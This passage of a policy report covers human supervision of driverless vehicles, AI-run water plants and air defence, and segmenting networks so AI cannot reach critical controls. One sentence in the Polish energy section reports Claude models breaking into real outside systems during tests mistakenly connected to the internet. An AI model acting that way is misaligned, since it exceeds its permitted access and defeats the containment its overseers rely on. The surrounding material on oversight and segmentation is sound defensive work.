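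The supervisor must also switch off the self-driving function when the system signals that this is necessary, and contact passengers after an emergency stop. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, must ensure that someone performs these tasks and must buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor. An ordinance issued in 2022 required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification. Such training would help a supervisor interpret a fault report, but it is less obviously useful for judging whether there is room to pass a van.

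During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, companies must now answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and whoever answers must know what the vehicle is doing.

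The California State Assembly describes two remote jobs. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant gives the vehicle advice or a new goal. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle and follow emergency workers' instructions. Remote drivers must have held a driving licence for three years and have no points for negligent driving. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the state first proposed a special permit for both jobs, but the final rules require it only for remote drivers. Assistants need an ordinary driving licence.

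The state accepts foreign licences, so both jobs can be done from abroad. An injured Californian might find it difficult to sue the individual but could still sue the manufacturer, which holds the state permit. The rules also leave a gap on fatigue, because they set no limit on driving hours for remote drivers of lighter vehicles. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, and taxi drivers in the state must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving.

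### Overseers and boards in EU law

The EU's AI Act places a broader duty on "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include safety components used to run road traffic or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI that controls chlorine dosing would probably count as high-risk. The duty does not apply to military systems, and the Act leaves most rules for self-driving cars to vehicle legislation.

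The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for these infrastructure uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Anyone relying on the later dates should confirm them in the current text of the Act. Once the duty applies, a deployer that breaches it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The organisation pays the fine, and the Act creates no separate penalty for the overseer.

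A water company's directors already have duties under EU cybersecurity law. The NIS2 directive requires the management bodies of important infrastructure companies to take training, approve measures against cyber risks and oversee how staff carry them out. National law must allow directors to be held liable for breaches. For the most critical companies, authorities can also seek to bar the chief executive temporarily from managerial duties if earlier enforcement has failed. The measures must address system faults and power failures as well as hackers. A board that lets a supplier connect an AI to its pump controls therefore cannot leave that risk to the IT department.

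These duties apply to directors through national laws, which were due by October 2024. Many countries were late, and Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. The directive also lets countries keep their own liability rules for public bodies and officials. That may weaken it for water supply, where many utilities are publicly owned.

### An individual or the organisation?

The case for naming one individual is that they cannot assume a colleague will act. Someone who knows they will have to explain any crash has a reason to read the fault reports and refuse an unsafe launch. Investigators also know whom to question first after an accident. Armed forces rely partly on this logic when they hold commanders responsible for their subordinates.

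But the named individual may have had no control over what went wrong. A remote assistant did not write the software or decide that one person could oversee 20 vehicles, and cannot pay for the lifetime care of someone who is paralysed. Companies may also be tempted to name a junior employee whom they can dismiss after a crash.

An organisation has the money, controls the budget and usually outlasts its employees. It can also correct a design fault in every vehicle at once. But it may have nobody who feels personally answerable, especially if a fine costs less than fixing the problem.

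The organisation should therefore owe the compensation and answer for design, staffing and maintenance. Individuals should answer for narrower tasks they have accepted and can perform. The British nomination is a good model because it covers only safety information and requires consent. It would be better if the law also guaranteed the nominated individual access to that information.

### Could the AI answer for itself?

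In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The Law Commission's 2025 paper also raised legal personality as a possible but radical way to fill gaps in liability.

Defenders of legal personhood for AI point out that a company is a legal person, although it has no mind or body. The law treats it as one so that people can make contracts with it and sue it. An AI could similarly hold insurance and a compensation fund. The family of the infant injured by the household robot could then claim from the robot's fund without proving that any of its makers was careless.

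A robot with legal personality would have only the money that someone gave it. A manufacturer could give it £10,000, leave it liable for a £2 million injury and protect the company's own assets. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the European proposal for such a status, and in 2020 the European Parliament itself concluded that legal personality was unnecessary. A court can disqualify or imprison a company's directors, but fining an AI would deter nobody unless a human or a company lost money. Courts can already order an owner to switch a machine off without treating the machine as a legal person.

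A law granting AI personhood could require a large fund and keep the manufacturer liable for any damages the fund doesn't cover. That would answer the main objection, but compulsory insurance would achieve the same result without creating a new kind of legal person. The case for personhood is stronger where an AI keeps running after its company has dissolved, leaving nobody to sue. Even then, the victim could be compensated only if somebody had already paid into a fund. The British requirement for a solvent entity at all times deals with this problem more directly.

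### One page for a shuttle service

A bus company that planned to run six driverless shuttles between a railway station and a hospital under the British scheme could assign the duties on one page.

| Who | Answers for | Must know | Must be able to | Money and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer, as self-driving entity | How the shuttles drive | Every fault, near miss and software version | Update or restrict the software | Funds for updates and penalties while the shuttles are in service |
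| Bus company, as licensed operating company | Handling problems on each journey | Each shuttle's location, load and condition | Send help or withdraw a shuttle | Motor insurance that also covers remote intervention |
| Bus company's head of safety, as nominated individual | The company's safety information | All incident reports, unedited | Report to the government without the sales team's approval | Cover for legal defence costs |
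| Duty manager | Staffing and suspending the service | Weather, roadworks and who is on shift | Suspend the route without asking anyone | Pay that does not depend on keeping the shuttles running |
| Remote assistant | Three named shuttles during a logged shift | Open faults and passengers who need help | Stop a shuttle, talk to passengers and call an ambulance | Cover under the company's policy, and paid handover time |

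The developer would nominate its own person to answer for the information it provides. The page should give real names and phone numbers, with a deputy for each person. The Department for Transport points out that a company that owns its fleet will probably be responsible for insuring it. An insurer would normally pay an injured passenger first and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

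The remote assistants change shift at 2 p.m., and the company pays them to overlap for 15 minutes. The outgoing assistant goes through each shuttle's open problems with her replacement. He checks that the video, the voice link and the stop command work, then accepts the shuttles one by one in the log. She answers for each shuttle until he accepts it. The duty managers change at noon, so that the control room's staff never all change at once.

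If a passenger faints in shuttle 2 at 1:55, the outgoing assistant keeps that shuttle until the ambulance crew has taken over, while her replacement accepts the other two. If the replacement does not turn up, the duty manager, who has the same training, takes the shuttles or has them stop at the next station or hospital stop and let everyone off. The assistant should not have to choose between working a double shift and leaving three shuttles unwatched. If she works the double shift and injures someone through a mistake made from tiredness, the bus company should answer for the staffing.

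## Checking that the supervisor can actually exercise control

Before the system goes into service, an organisation should test whether the named remote assistant or duty manager could prevent an accident, because naming them does not show that they could. It should repeat the test whenever the software, the staffing or the number of machines changes.

### Five conditions and a test for each

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person overseeing an AI needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the intervention has to be available and work in the circumstances. For someone supervising a physical machine, most of these requirements amount to having information, understanding, time, authority and a working means of intervention.

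| Condition | Test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Hide the screen at a random moment and ask what each machine is doing | The supervisor does not know that shuttle 2 has stopped |
| Understanding | Replay recorded cases, including some where the system was wrong, and count the errors the supervisor catches | The supervisor approves a dangerous chlorine dose because the software rates it "high confidence" |
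| Time | Measure from the alert to a completed, correct action, and compare the slowest results with the time available | One driver in ten needs longer than the car allows |
| Authority | Run an unannounced drill that calls for a stop | The supervisor phones a manager for permission first |
| Means of intervention | Use the real stop control on running equipment, then repeat with the network link cut | The stop command never reaches the pump |

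The organisation should test ordinary staff near the end of a night shift, because rested volunteers will perform better than tired staff. A supervisor has to pass every test, because an engineer who spots a fault, understands it and has permission to act still cannot close a valve if the controller does not respond to the command. CISA and its partner agencies warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so a water company should have each shift practise manual dosing.

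Remote supervisors also depend on the network. For its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to seven American self-driving companies. Those that gave figures reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, whose remote staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph, gave no figure.

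### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have measured the time condition most often in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An older analysis it cites, covering 520 cases, found an average of 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

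At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres per second, so it covers about 98 metres in the 2.72 seconds the average driver takes to respond. If the driver then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs another 93 metres to stop. An obstacle would therefore have to be at least 191 metres away when the alert sounded for the car to stop in time. At the average response time in the slowest study, the car would travel 715 metres before the driver first steered or braked.

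A time limit for taking back control would be too short for many people if it were based on the average, because some drivers take far longer than most. Takeover times from real roads are shorter. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. But most of these were probably by test drivers paid to watch the road, so they are weak evidence of how quickly an owner who is reading would take over.

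Drivers can also touch the brake before they are ready to drive well. Researchers often allow distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues point to evidence that drivers given this long still have a poor grasp of their surroundings. The studies they compared recommended limits of 5 to 15 seconds, which left drivers an average of six seconds to act after resuming control. If the warning comes much earlier, a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss the request as a false alarm.

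The ten-second minimum in UN Regulation No. 157 is in the middle of the recommended range. It would be enough for most drivers in these studies, but not for the slowest. A car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in that time. Liang and colleagues would prefer the car to predict how long its driver needs and add a buffer, but the method they developed for this in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) still needs validation on real roads.

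### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Later studies have found similar declines in many other monitoring tasks, and modern AI does not make people better at watching for rare events.

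In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a simulator study of smells and sounds as takeover reminders, participants monitored 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving with nothing else to do. The researchers chose this design because earlier work had linked long, undemanding drives to sleepiness and lower readiness. They also caution that reaction time alone is a poor measure of readiness, because a fast takeover can still involve abrupt braking or a large sideways movement.

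Twenty minutes is short compared with a night in a control room, where a serious alarm might come once a year. Airport security partly addresses this problem with software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into an X-ray scan for the screener to spot. A water company could do the same with simulated faults. This would keep staff alert and show how many faults they miss, as long as nobody could mistake a real fault for a drill.

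### Following advice about a target

Even an alert supervisor may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for this bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, who were of similar age and had also attended university.

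Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

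The cadets also took more account of how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described it as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI help officers use it well. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot show it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. And a 12-minute survey taken for a little course credit is very different from combat.

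The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds counted matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure appears to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

For supervisors, the experiment's biggest limitation is that it measured only whether people acted on bad advice. It could not measure whether they missed a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Someone watching a car or a pumping station is more likely to make that second mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the software may therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining errors.

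### Forty vehicles and one supervisor

Suppose one supervisor looks after 40 driverless vans, and each needs one minute of help every 40 minutes. Together the vans need help 60 times an hour, which takes up all 60 minutes. The supervisor has no time left to write up an incident, take a break or deal with a problem that takes two minutes.

In practice, some requests would also overlap. If they arrived at random, the average wait under the standard queueing formula would be 30 seconds with 20 vans, 90 seconds with 30, and four and a half minutes with 36. With 40, the backlog would tend to keep growing. However, *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of people guiding automated vehicles past roadworks, found that participants could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one.

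Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. The staff respond when a car requests help rather than watching continuously, and the car can reject their advice. If each answer took a minute and every car were on the road, the staff could keep up only if each car requested help less than once every 43 minutes on average. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Waymo and the other six companies that Senator Markey's office asked all refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. A regulator should insist on that number before accepting any ratio of staff to vehicles.

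Having enough staff for the average number of requests is little help when one event affects the whole fleet. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some first sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Just over 800 Waymo taxis entered the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If they had all sent requests at once, and each request took one minute to answer, the last car would have waited about 11 minutes, even with all 70 staff working only on San Francisco.

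The same shortage could arise nationally. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimated that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support a nationwide fleet in normal conditions, assuming one request per vehicle every 397 hours. But if an emergency caused 147,000 vehicles to send requests at once, there would be nearly eight requests per operator, even with all the operators on duty.

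### The Patriot crews in 2003

The two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft show that a supervisor can have the power to intervene but little real control. On March 23, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they were inexperienced and had no direct link to battalion headquarters, which they could have asked about friendly aircraft.

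The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. It also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and engage early. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft. The crew had some time to wait, but their training discouraged them from doing so.

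Two days later another battery locked on to an American F-16, SpaceNews reported. The Army then introduced measures to put people firmly in control, but in April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. Extra checks add little safety if the people making them all rely on the same misleading radar picture.

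Two of the 11 Patriot launches in the war hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the laboratory's investigators recommended redesigning the automation to give operators effective control and reconsidering how much expertise crews need. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley, the Army psychologist who led later efforts to improve crews' vigilance, blamed a mix of human and machine failures. Breaking Defense quotes him calling an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

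In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding uses the Patriot case to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to such accidents. The overly broad criteria fit this explanation well, since no crew could have fixed them during an engagement.

The Patriot crews had the authority and means to stop a launch, but lacked the information and training to know when they should. An investigator who asked only whether a human could have intervened would have missed these reasons why nobody did.

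### When the supervisor cannot keep up

An organisation whose supervisors fail the tests can slow the system down. At 60 km/h, the original speed limit for automated lane-keeping under the UN regulation, the average driver needs about 65 metres to stop, including 45 before reacting, compared with 191 metres at 130 km/h. An air-defence commander can slow the system by requiring a person to confirm each launch. This would have been sensible in Iraq, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, but could be disastrous during a large missile attack.

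Giving supervisors fewer machines also gives them more time. With 20 vans instead of 40, the supervisor in the example would have 30 spare minutes an hour. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress. Such ratios are expensive, and they don't prevent boredom, since someone responsible for three reliable vans might wait all night for a single request.

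A third option is for the machine to stop safely by itself. This works well when stopping is harmless, as it usually is for a factory robot. A waterworks can close its inlet for a while, but its customers will eventually run out of water. In San Francisco, the stopped robotaxis were themselves the hazard. Stanford CIS observed that some blocked others, and the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo told its regulator that more than 96% of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, but people had to retrieve the rest. A company that relies on safe stops should therefore specify where its vehicles may stop and who will collect them.

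The last option is to remove the human role. After the blackout, Waymo told city officials that it could now notify its cars of a regional outage, so they would not need to contact a person at dark traffic lights (ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). This removes a bottleneck, but also a possible check. A company that makes this choice should accept full responsibility for what its machines do, because it has decided that nobody else will be able to stop them. Removing the role on those terms is better than keeping a supervisor who the company knows would fail.

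### Does a human check add safety?

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

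Ramos believes AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He argues that a soldier in close combat can judge intent and context, such as whether a child beside a road is playing or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His experience is stronger evidence about accountability than about safety, because an officer with elite troops and good communications still made the mistake, but everyone knew who had made it.

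Sceptics reply that the human is often there mainly to take the blame. Some scholars call this role a "moral crumple zone" and see it in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The US Navy initially blamed the crew of the USS John McCain for a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors. *Machine Failing* recounts that later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

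A human check can introduce an error. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). No one was hit. The companies had assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Five other vehicles, with human drivers, also passed the bus.

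Whether a check helps depends largely on what the person checking can add. Headquarters staff who know that a friendly aircraft is due can correct a radar operator, and an engineer who knows that a colleague replaced a sensor that morning can question its readings. Someone who sees only the machine's conclusion and has two seconds to approve it will rarely catch a mistake.

Organisations can measure the difference their supervisors make by counting the errors they catch and the errors they introduce. If a company has never done so, courts and regulators should give little weight to its claim that a human was supervising. For example, to judge Waymo's school-bus checks, a regulator would need to know how many illegal passes the remote staff had prevented and how many they had caused.

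## Separating the AI from the controls it could damage

Even a well-trained supervisor will miss some errors, so an organisation should also limit what the AI can reach. The usual method is segmentation, which divides a network into parts and controls the traffic between them. If the software that forecasts water demand has no connection to the chlorine pumps, it cannot change the chlorine dose, even if it malfunctions or a hacker takes it over.

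### The layers of a water plant

Screens in a water plant's control room show tank levels, pressures and which pumps are running. Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers in cabinets near the equipment, read the sensors and switch the pumps on and off. The sensors, controllers and screens are all operational technology (OT), meaning computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The plant also has an office network for email and billing.

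Engineers often describe such a site with the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s. It sorts equipment into levels by proximity to the physical process. In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies issued guidance on AI in OT that gives possible uses of AI at each level.

| Level | At a water plant | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, pumps and valves | Supplying data to train a model |
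| 1: Local controllers | The controller that starts a pump when a tank runs low | A small model that spots abnormal readings |
| 2: Local supervision | The screens for one treatment line | Warning staff of early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | The database of past readings from the whole plant | Predicting maintenance and recommending settings |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Email, billing and purchasing | Planning work with a language model, using exported data |

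Mistakes at the lower levels do harm faster. If a language model on the office network orders the wrong spare part, someone can send it back, but a faulty model inside a controller could overflow a tank before anyone looks at a screen.

Newer equipment does not always fit the model. A pump controller with built-in AI may need a connection to its maker's servers, which would link Level 1 directly to the internet. CISA and its partners advise companies to ask whether such a product can work on site without a continuous connection and to keep control over when its AI features are on.

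### Zones and the passages between them

Engineers divide the plant into security zones, each containing equipment that needs similar protection. A water company might put chlorine dosing in one zone, the filters in another and the office in a third. The international standards for industrial security, ISA/IEC 62443, call the connections between zones "conduits". A firewall in each conduit blocks any traffic the company has not approved.

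A buffer network, known as a demilitarised zone, usually separates the office network from the plant network. The plant sends a copy of its readings to a server in the buffer, and the office collects them from there, so the two networks never connect directly. An engineer working from home first logs in to a "jump host", a computer that staff can monitor and shut off. From there, the engineer can reach only the equipment the company has approved.

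For the strictest separation, a company can install a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. One common design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the office end. A hacker who controls every computer in the office still cannot send a command to the plant through that fibre.

But the plant will need software updates, which someone has to bring in another way, often on a USB stick. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that removable media are a significant route for attackers into isolated systems. An expensive diode is probably a waste of money if the company lets contractors plug in their own USB sticks.

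### Sending data out and keeping commands in

An AI can analyse a plant without being able to enter its network. In the December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI. For example, a plant server could send pump readings to the AI once a minute. The AI could not open a connection to fetch any other reading, so an engineer would have to add it to the feed.

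The agencies are more cautious about AI that controls equipment, because a problem may escalate before staff notice it. Where an AI updates the instructions that run a process, they recommend using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. But the guidance is voluntary, and its advice to "limit" active control without a human in the loop sets no maximum, so a company could give an AI control of half its pumps and still claim to have followed the advice.

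The guidance is more useful on what should happen when the AI fails. Companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before the plant returns to conventional automation. Their emergency procedures should also explain how to bypass the AI. For example, a water company might switch off the AI if the data it uses is more than five minutes old. The controllers would then follow a fixed rule, such as starting a pump when the tank is 40% full and stopping it at 90%.

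That fallback needs regular use. If the company has run its pumps with AI for three years, nobody may have noticed that the old rule no longer suits a town with 2,000 new homes. Running the plant without the AI for one shift a month would reveal the problem while it is still easy to fix.

### Zero trust in an old plant

Older security designs focused on keeping intruders out and largely trusted anyone already inside. Zero trust assumes that an intruder has already got in. Each request must pass a check of who is making it and in what circumstances, even if it comes from a computer inside the plant.

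The April 2026 guide, which CISA wrote with the Pentagon, the FBI and the Departments of Energy and State, adapts this idea to OT. The agencies say that applying every office security measure to a plant would be neither reasonable nor feasible. Some controllers are decades old and cannot check a user's identity, and an ordinary security scan can knock an old device offline. A login system that locks out an engineer during a chemical leak could lead to deaths, so the agencies insist on emergency access, with temporary accounts and strict auditing.

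Segmentation therefore has to provide much of the protection that the old devices cannot. CISA and the other agencies recommend separating safety systems from the systems that run the process, so that an intruder in one cannot disable the other. They also want each zone to keep working if the company cuts its links to the rest. The office and the plant should have separate login systems, because otherwise a stolen office password might give an intruder access to the plant's controls.

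The guide has little on AI, but one of its measures suits AI especially well. Some controllers let a company set read or write permission for each data point. An AI could then read every pressure sensor in the plant but write only to the speed setting of pump 3. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give each person or program only the access its task requires. Such permissions are a much stronger safeguard than telling the AI to leave the other settings alone, because the controller would block any attempt to change them.

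The agencies also recommend that engineering and safety staff review each change to a plant, and that the company back up the system before and after. A new version of an AI model should go through the same process. Otherwise, a supplier's update could change how the pumps run without anyone at the plant approving it.

### An AI that recommends pump settings

Suppose a water plant has six pumps that push treated water into the town. Its control network has 40 settings that staff can change: six pump speeds, six start and stop commands, ten valve positions, four chemical doses and 14 alarm limits. The company buys an AI that recommends pump speeds to save electricity.

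The company can connect the AI in several ways.

| Design | Settings an intruder could change through the AI | Pump speeds an intruder could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to the whole control network | 40 | 0–100% |
| Write access to pump speeds only | 6 | 0–100% |
| Pump speeds only, with a supervisor's approval | 6, if the supervisor approves | 0–100% |
| Pump speeds only, with approval and independent limits | 6, if the supervisor approves | 75–90% |
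| Read-only feed | 0 | None |

With full write access, an intruder could change both the chemical doses and the alarm limits that should alert staff. A faulty model would be less dangerous, since its mistakes would mostly affect pump speeds. But a software error could still send a value to the wrong setting, and nothing would stop it. Restricting the AI to the six pump speeds removes 34 of the 40 settings from its reach without making its recommendations less useful.

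A supervisor's approval helps only if it is checked by a computer on the plant's side of the boundary that the AI cannot alter. If the approval button runs on the AI's server, an intruder there could approve their own commands.

With a read-only feed, the AI displays its recommendations on a separate screen and staff type in the ones they accept. An intruder could still mislead the staff, but could not send commands to a pump. The feed also lets an intruder see how the plant runs, so the company still needs rules on who may read the data.

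The speed limits come from the plant's physics. The pressure from a pump of this kind rises roughly with the square of its speed. Suppose the pumps produce 10 bar at full speed, the pipes can safely take 9 bar, and homes at the top of the hill lose their supply below 5 bar. At 90% speed the pressure is about 8.1 bar (0.9 × 0.9 × 10), and at 75% it is about 5.6 bar, both within the safe range.

Engineers should put these limits in a separate controller with its own pressure sensor, where the AI cannot change them. Otherwise the AI could override them, much as the master controller at Rosebery overrode its backup.

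Even with these limits, an intruder could swing all six pumps between 75% and 90% every few seconds, and the pressure surges could damage the pipes. The company could prevent this by limiting changes to one percentage point a minute. A pump would then take 15 minutes to cross the permitted range, giving staff time to notice.

If the AI recommends new speeds every five minutes, the plant's supervisors have to approve 288 sets of settings a day, and they would soon stop reading them. The company would do better to let the AI set the six speeds directly within the independent limits, or to have a supervisor approve one schedule each morning. The read-only feed is still worth the extra typing for chlorine dosing, because a bad dose can make people ill and the right dose changes with the water.

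### Between a car's radio and its brakes

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that exchange messages over internal networks. The entertainment system connects to phones and the internet. It also needs some information from the rest of the car, such as the speed if it turns up the music as the car goes faster, but it doesn't need to send messages to the brakes.

Carmakers put a gateway between the driving system and the entertainment system, much like the buffer network at a water plant. The gateway should pass the car's speed to the entertainment system and block any braking or steering command coming back. The planned British rules require the built-in screen to switch off for a takeover, which also needs only a one-way message from the driving system.

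In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed the danger of weak separation between a vehicle's systems. They took control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely through its entertainment system and interfered with its brakes and transmission. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Under UN Regulation No. 155, many countries now require manufacturers to show that they manage such risks before they can sell a new type of car.

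Voice assistants make the separation harder, because people want to use them to give the car instructions. A passenger in a self-driving car might tell the assistant to stop at the next café. The assistant should be able to pass on that request, but the driving system should determine where it is safe to stop. If the assistant misheard the passenger and sent a request to stop immediately on a motorway, the driving system would reject it.

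### Attacks on Polish energy plants

On December 29, 2025, during a period of snowstorms, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They damaged the equipment that let the grid company communicate with the sites and control them remotely. The sites kept producing electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. The attackers had broken into the sites' internal networks, but power production did not depend on the remote link.

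The same day, attackers tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They had already obtained accounts that let them move freely through its systems, so the divisions inside the network gave little protection. Security software on the plant's computers blocked the destructive program, and no customers lost heat.

At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, attackers managed to shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for use in the plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traced the attack to a private mobile network that was supposed to be separate from the public internet. A misconfiguration let any device on that network communicate with any other, so the attackers could reach the plant from another device.

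The network boundary failed, but the plant's staff responded quickly and skillfully, which kept the outage short and customers' heating uninterrupted. They began restoring the plant at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still active in the network, The Hacker News (2026) reported. If the staff had forgotten how to run the plant by hand, 50,000 people might have lost heat in midwinter.

CERT Polska found that other Polish organisations commonly used the same configuration, and it believes the practice is widespread abroad. A diagram showing separate networks is therefore poor evidence that they are actually separate. A company should have someone try to cross the boundary, and repeat the test after any change. Misconfiguration has also caused AI containment to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude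 models broke into real outside systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet.

### American water systems in July 2026

On July 26 and 27, 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. The Hacker News reported that Plymouth lost communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but kept them running manually. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

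Other states had similar attacks. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water. By late August, CISA had counted more than 100 systems targeted in July alone. In December, McLaughlin's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reported that the hackers had compromised hundreds of American facilities and hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries.

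*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers in these cases connected straight to mobile modems, with no firewall or gateway between them and the internet. The attackers locked staff out of the controllers and cut off monitoring. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (FBI and EPA, 2026) reports that some utilities had flooding or lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

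The damage depended partly on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. The same applies to AI. A utility may lose its water supply if it loses an AI that runs its pumps, but it loses only some advice if the AI could only read its data.

Some utilities may not have known about the modems. In an alert on July 30, CISA (2026) warned that suppliers and contractors sometimes install them without documentation, and that routine security scans may miss them. The utility should still be held responsible for the connection, because it runs the plant and can inspect its own cabinets. A contractor who left a modem open to the internet without telling the utility should share the blame. Utilities could avoid much of this dispute over blame by naming one person who keeps a list of every connection to the plant and must approve each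 new one.

The FBI and EPA suggested, among other remedies, moving modems onto private mobile networks, which would be much safer than exposing them directly to the internet. But nine days later CERT Polska reported that attackers had entered the smaller heating plant through such a network. Utilities that follow the American advice should also make sure that devices on the private network cannot all reach one another.

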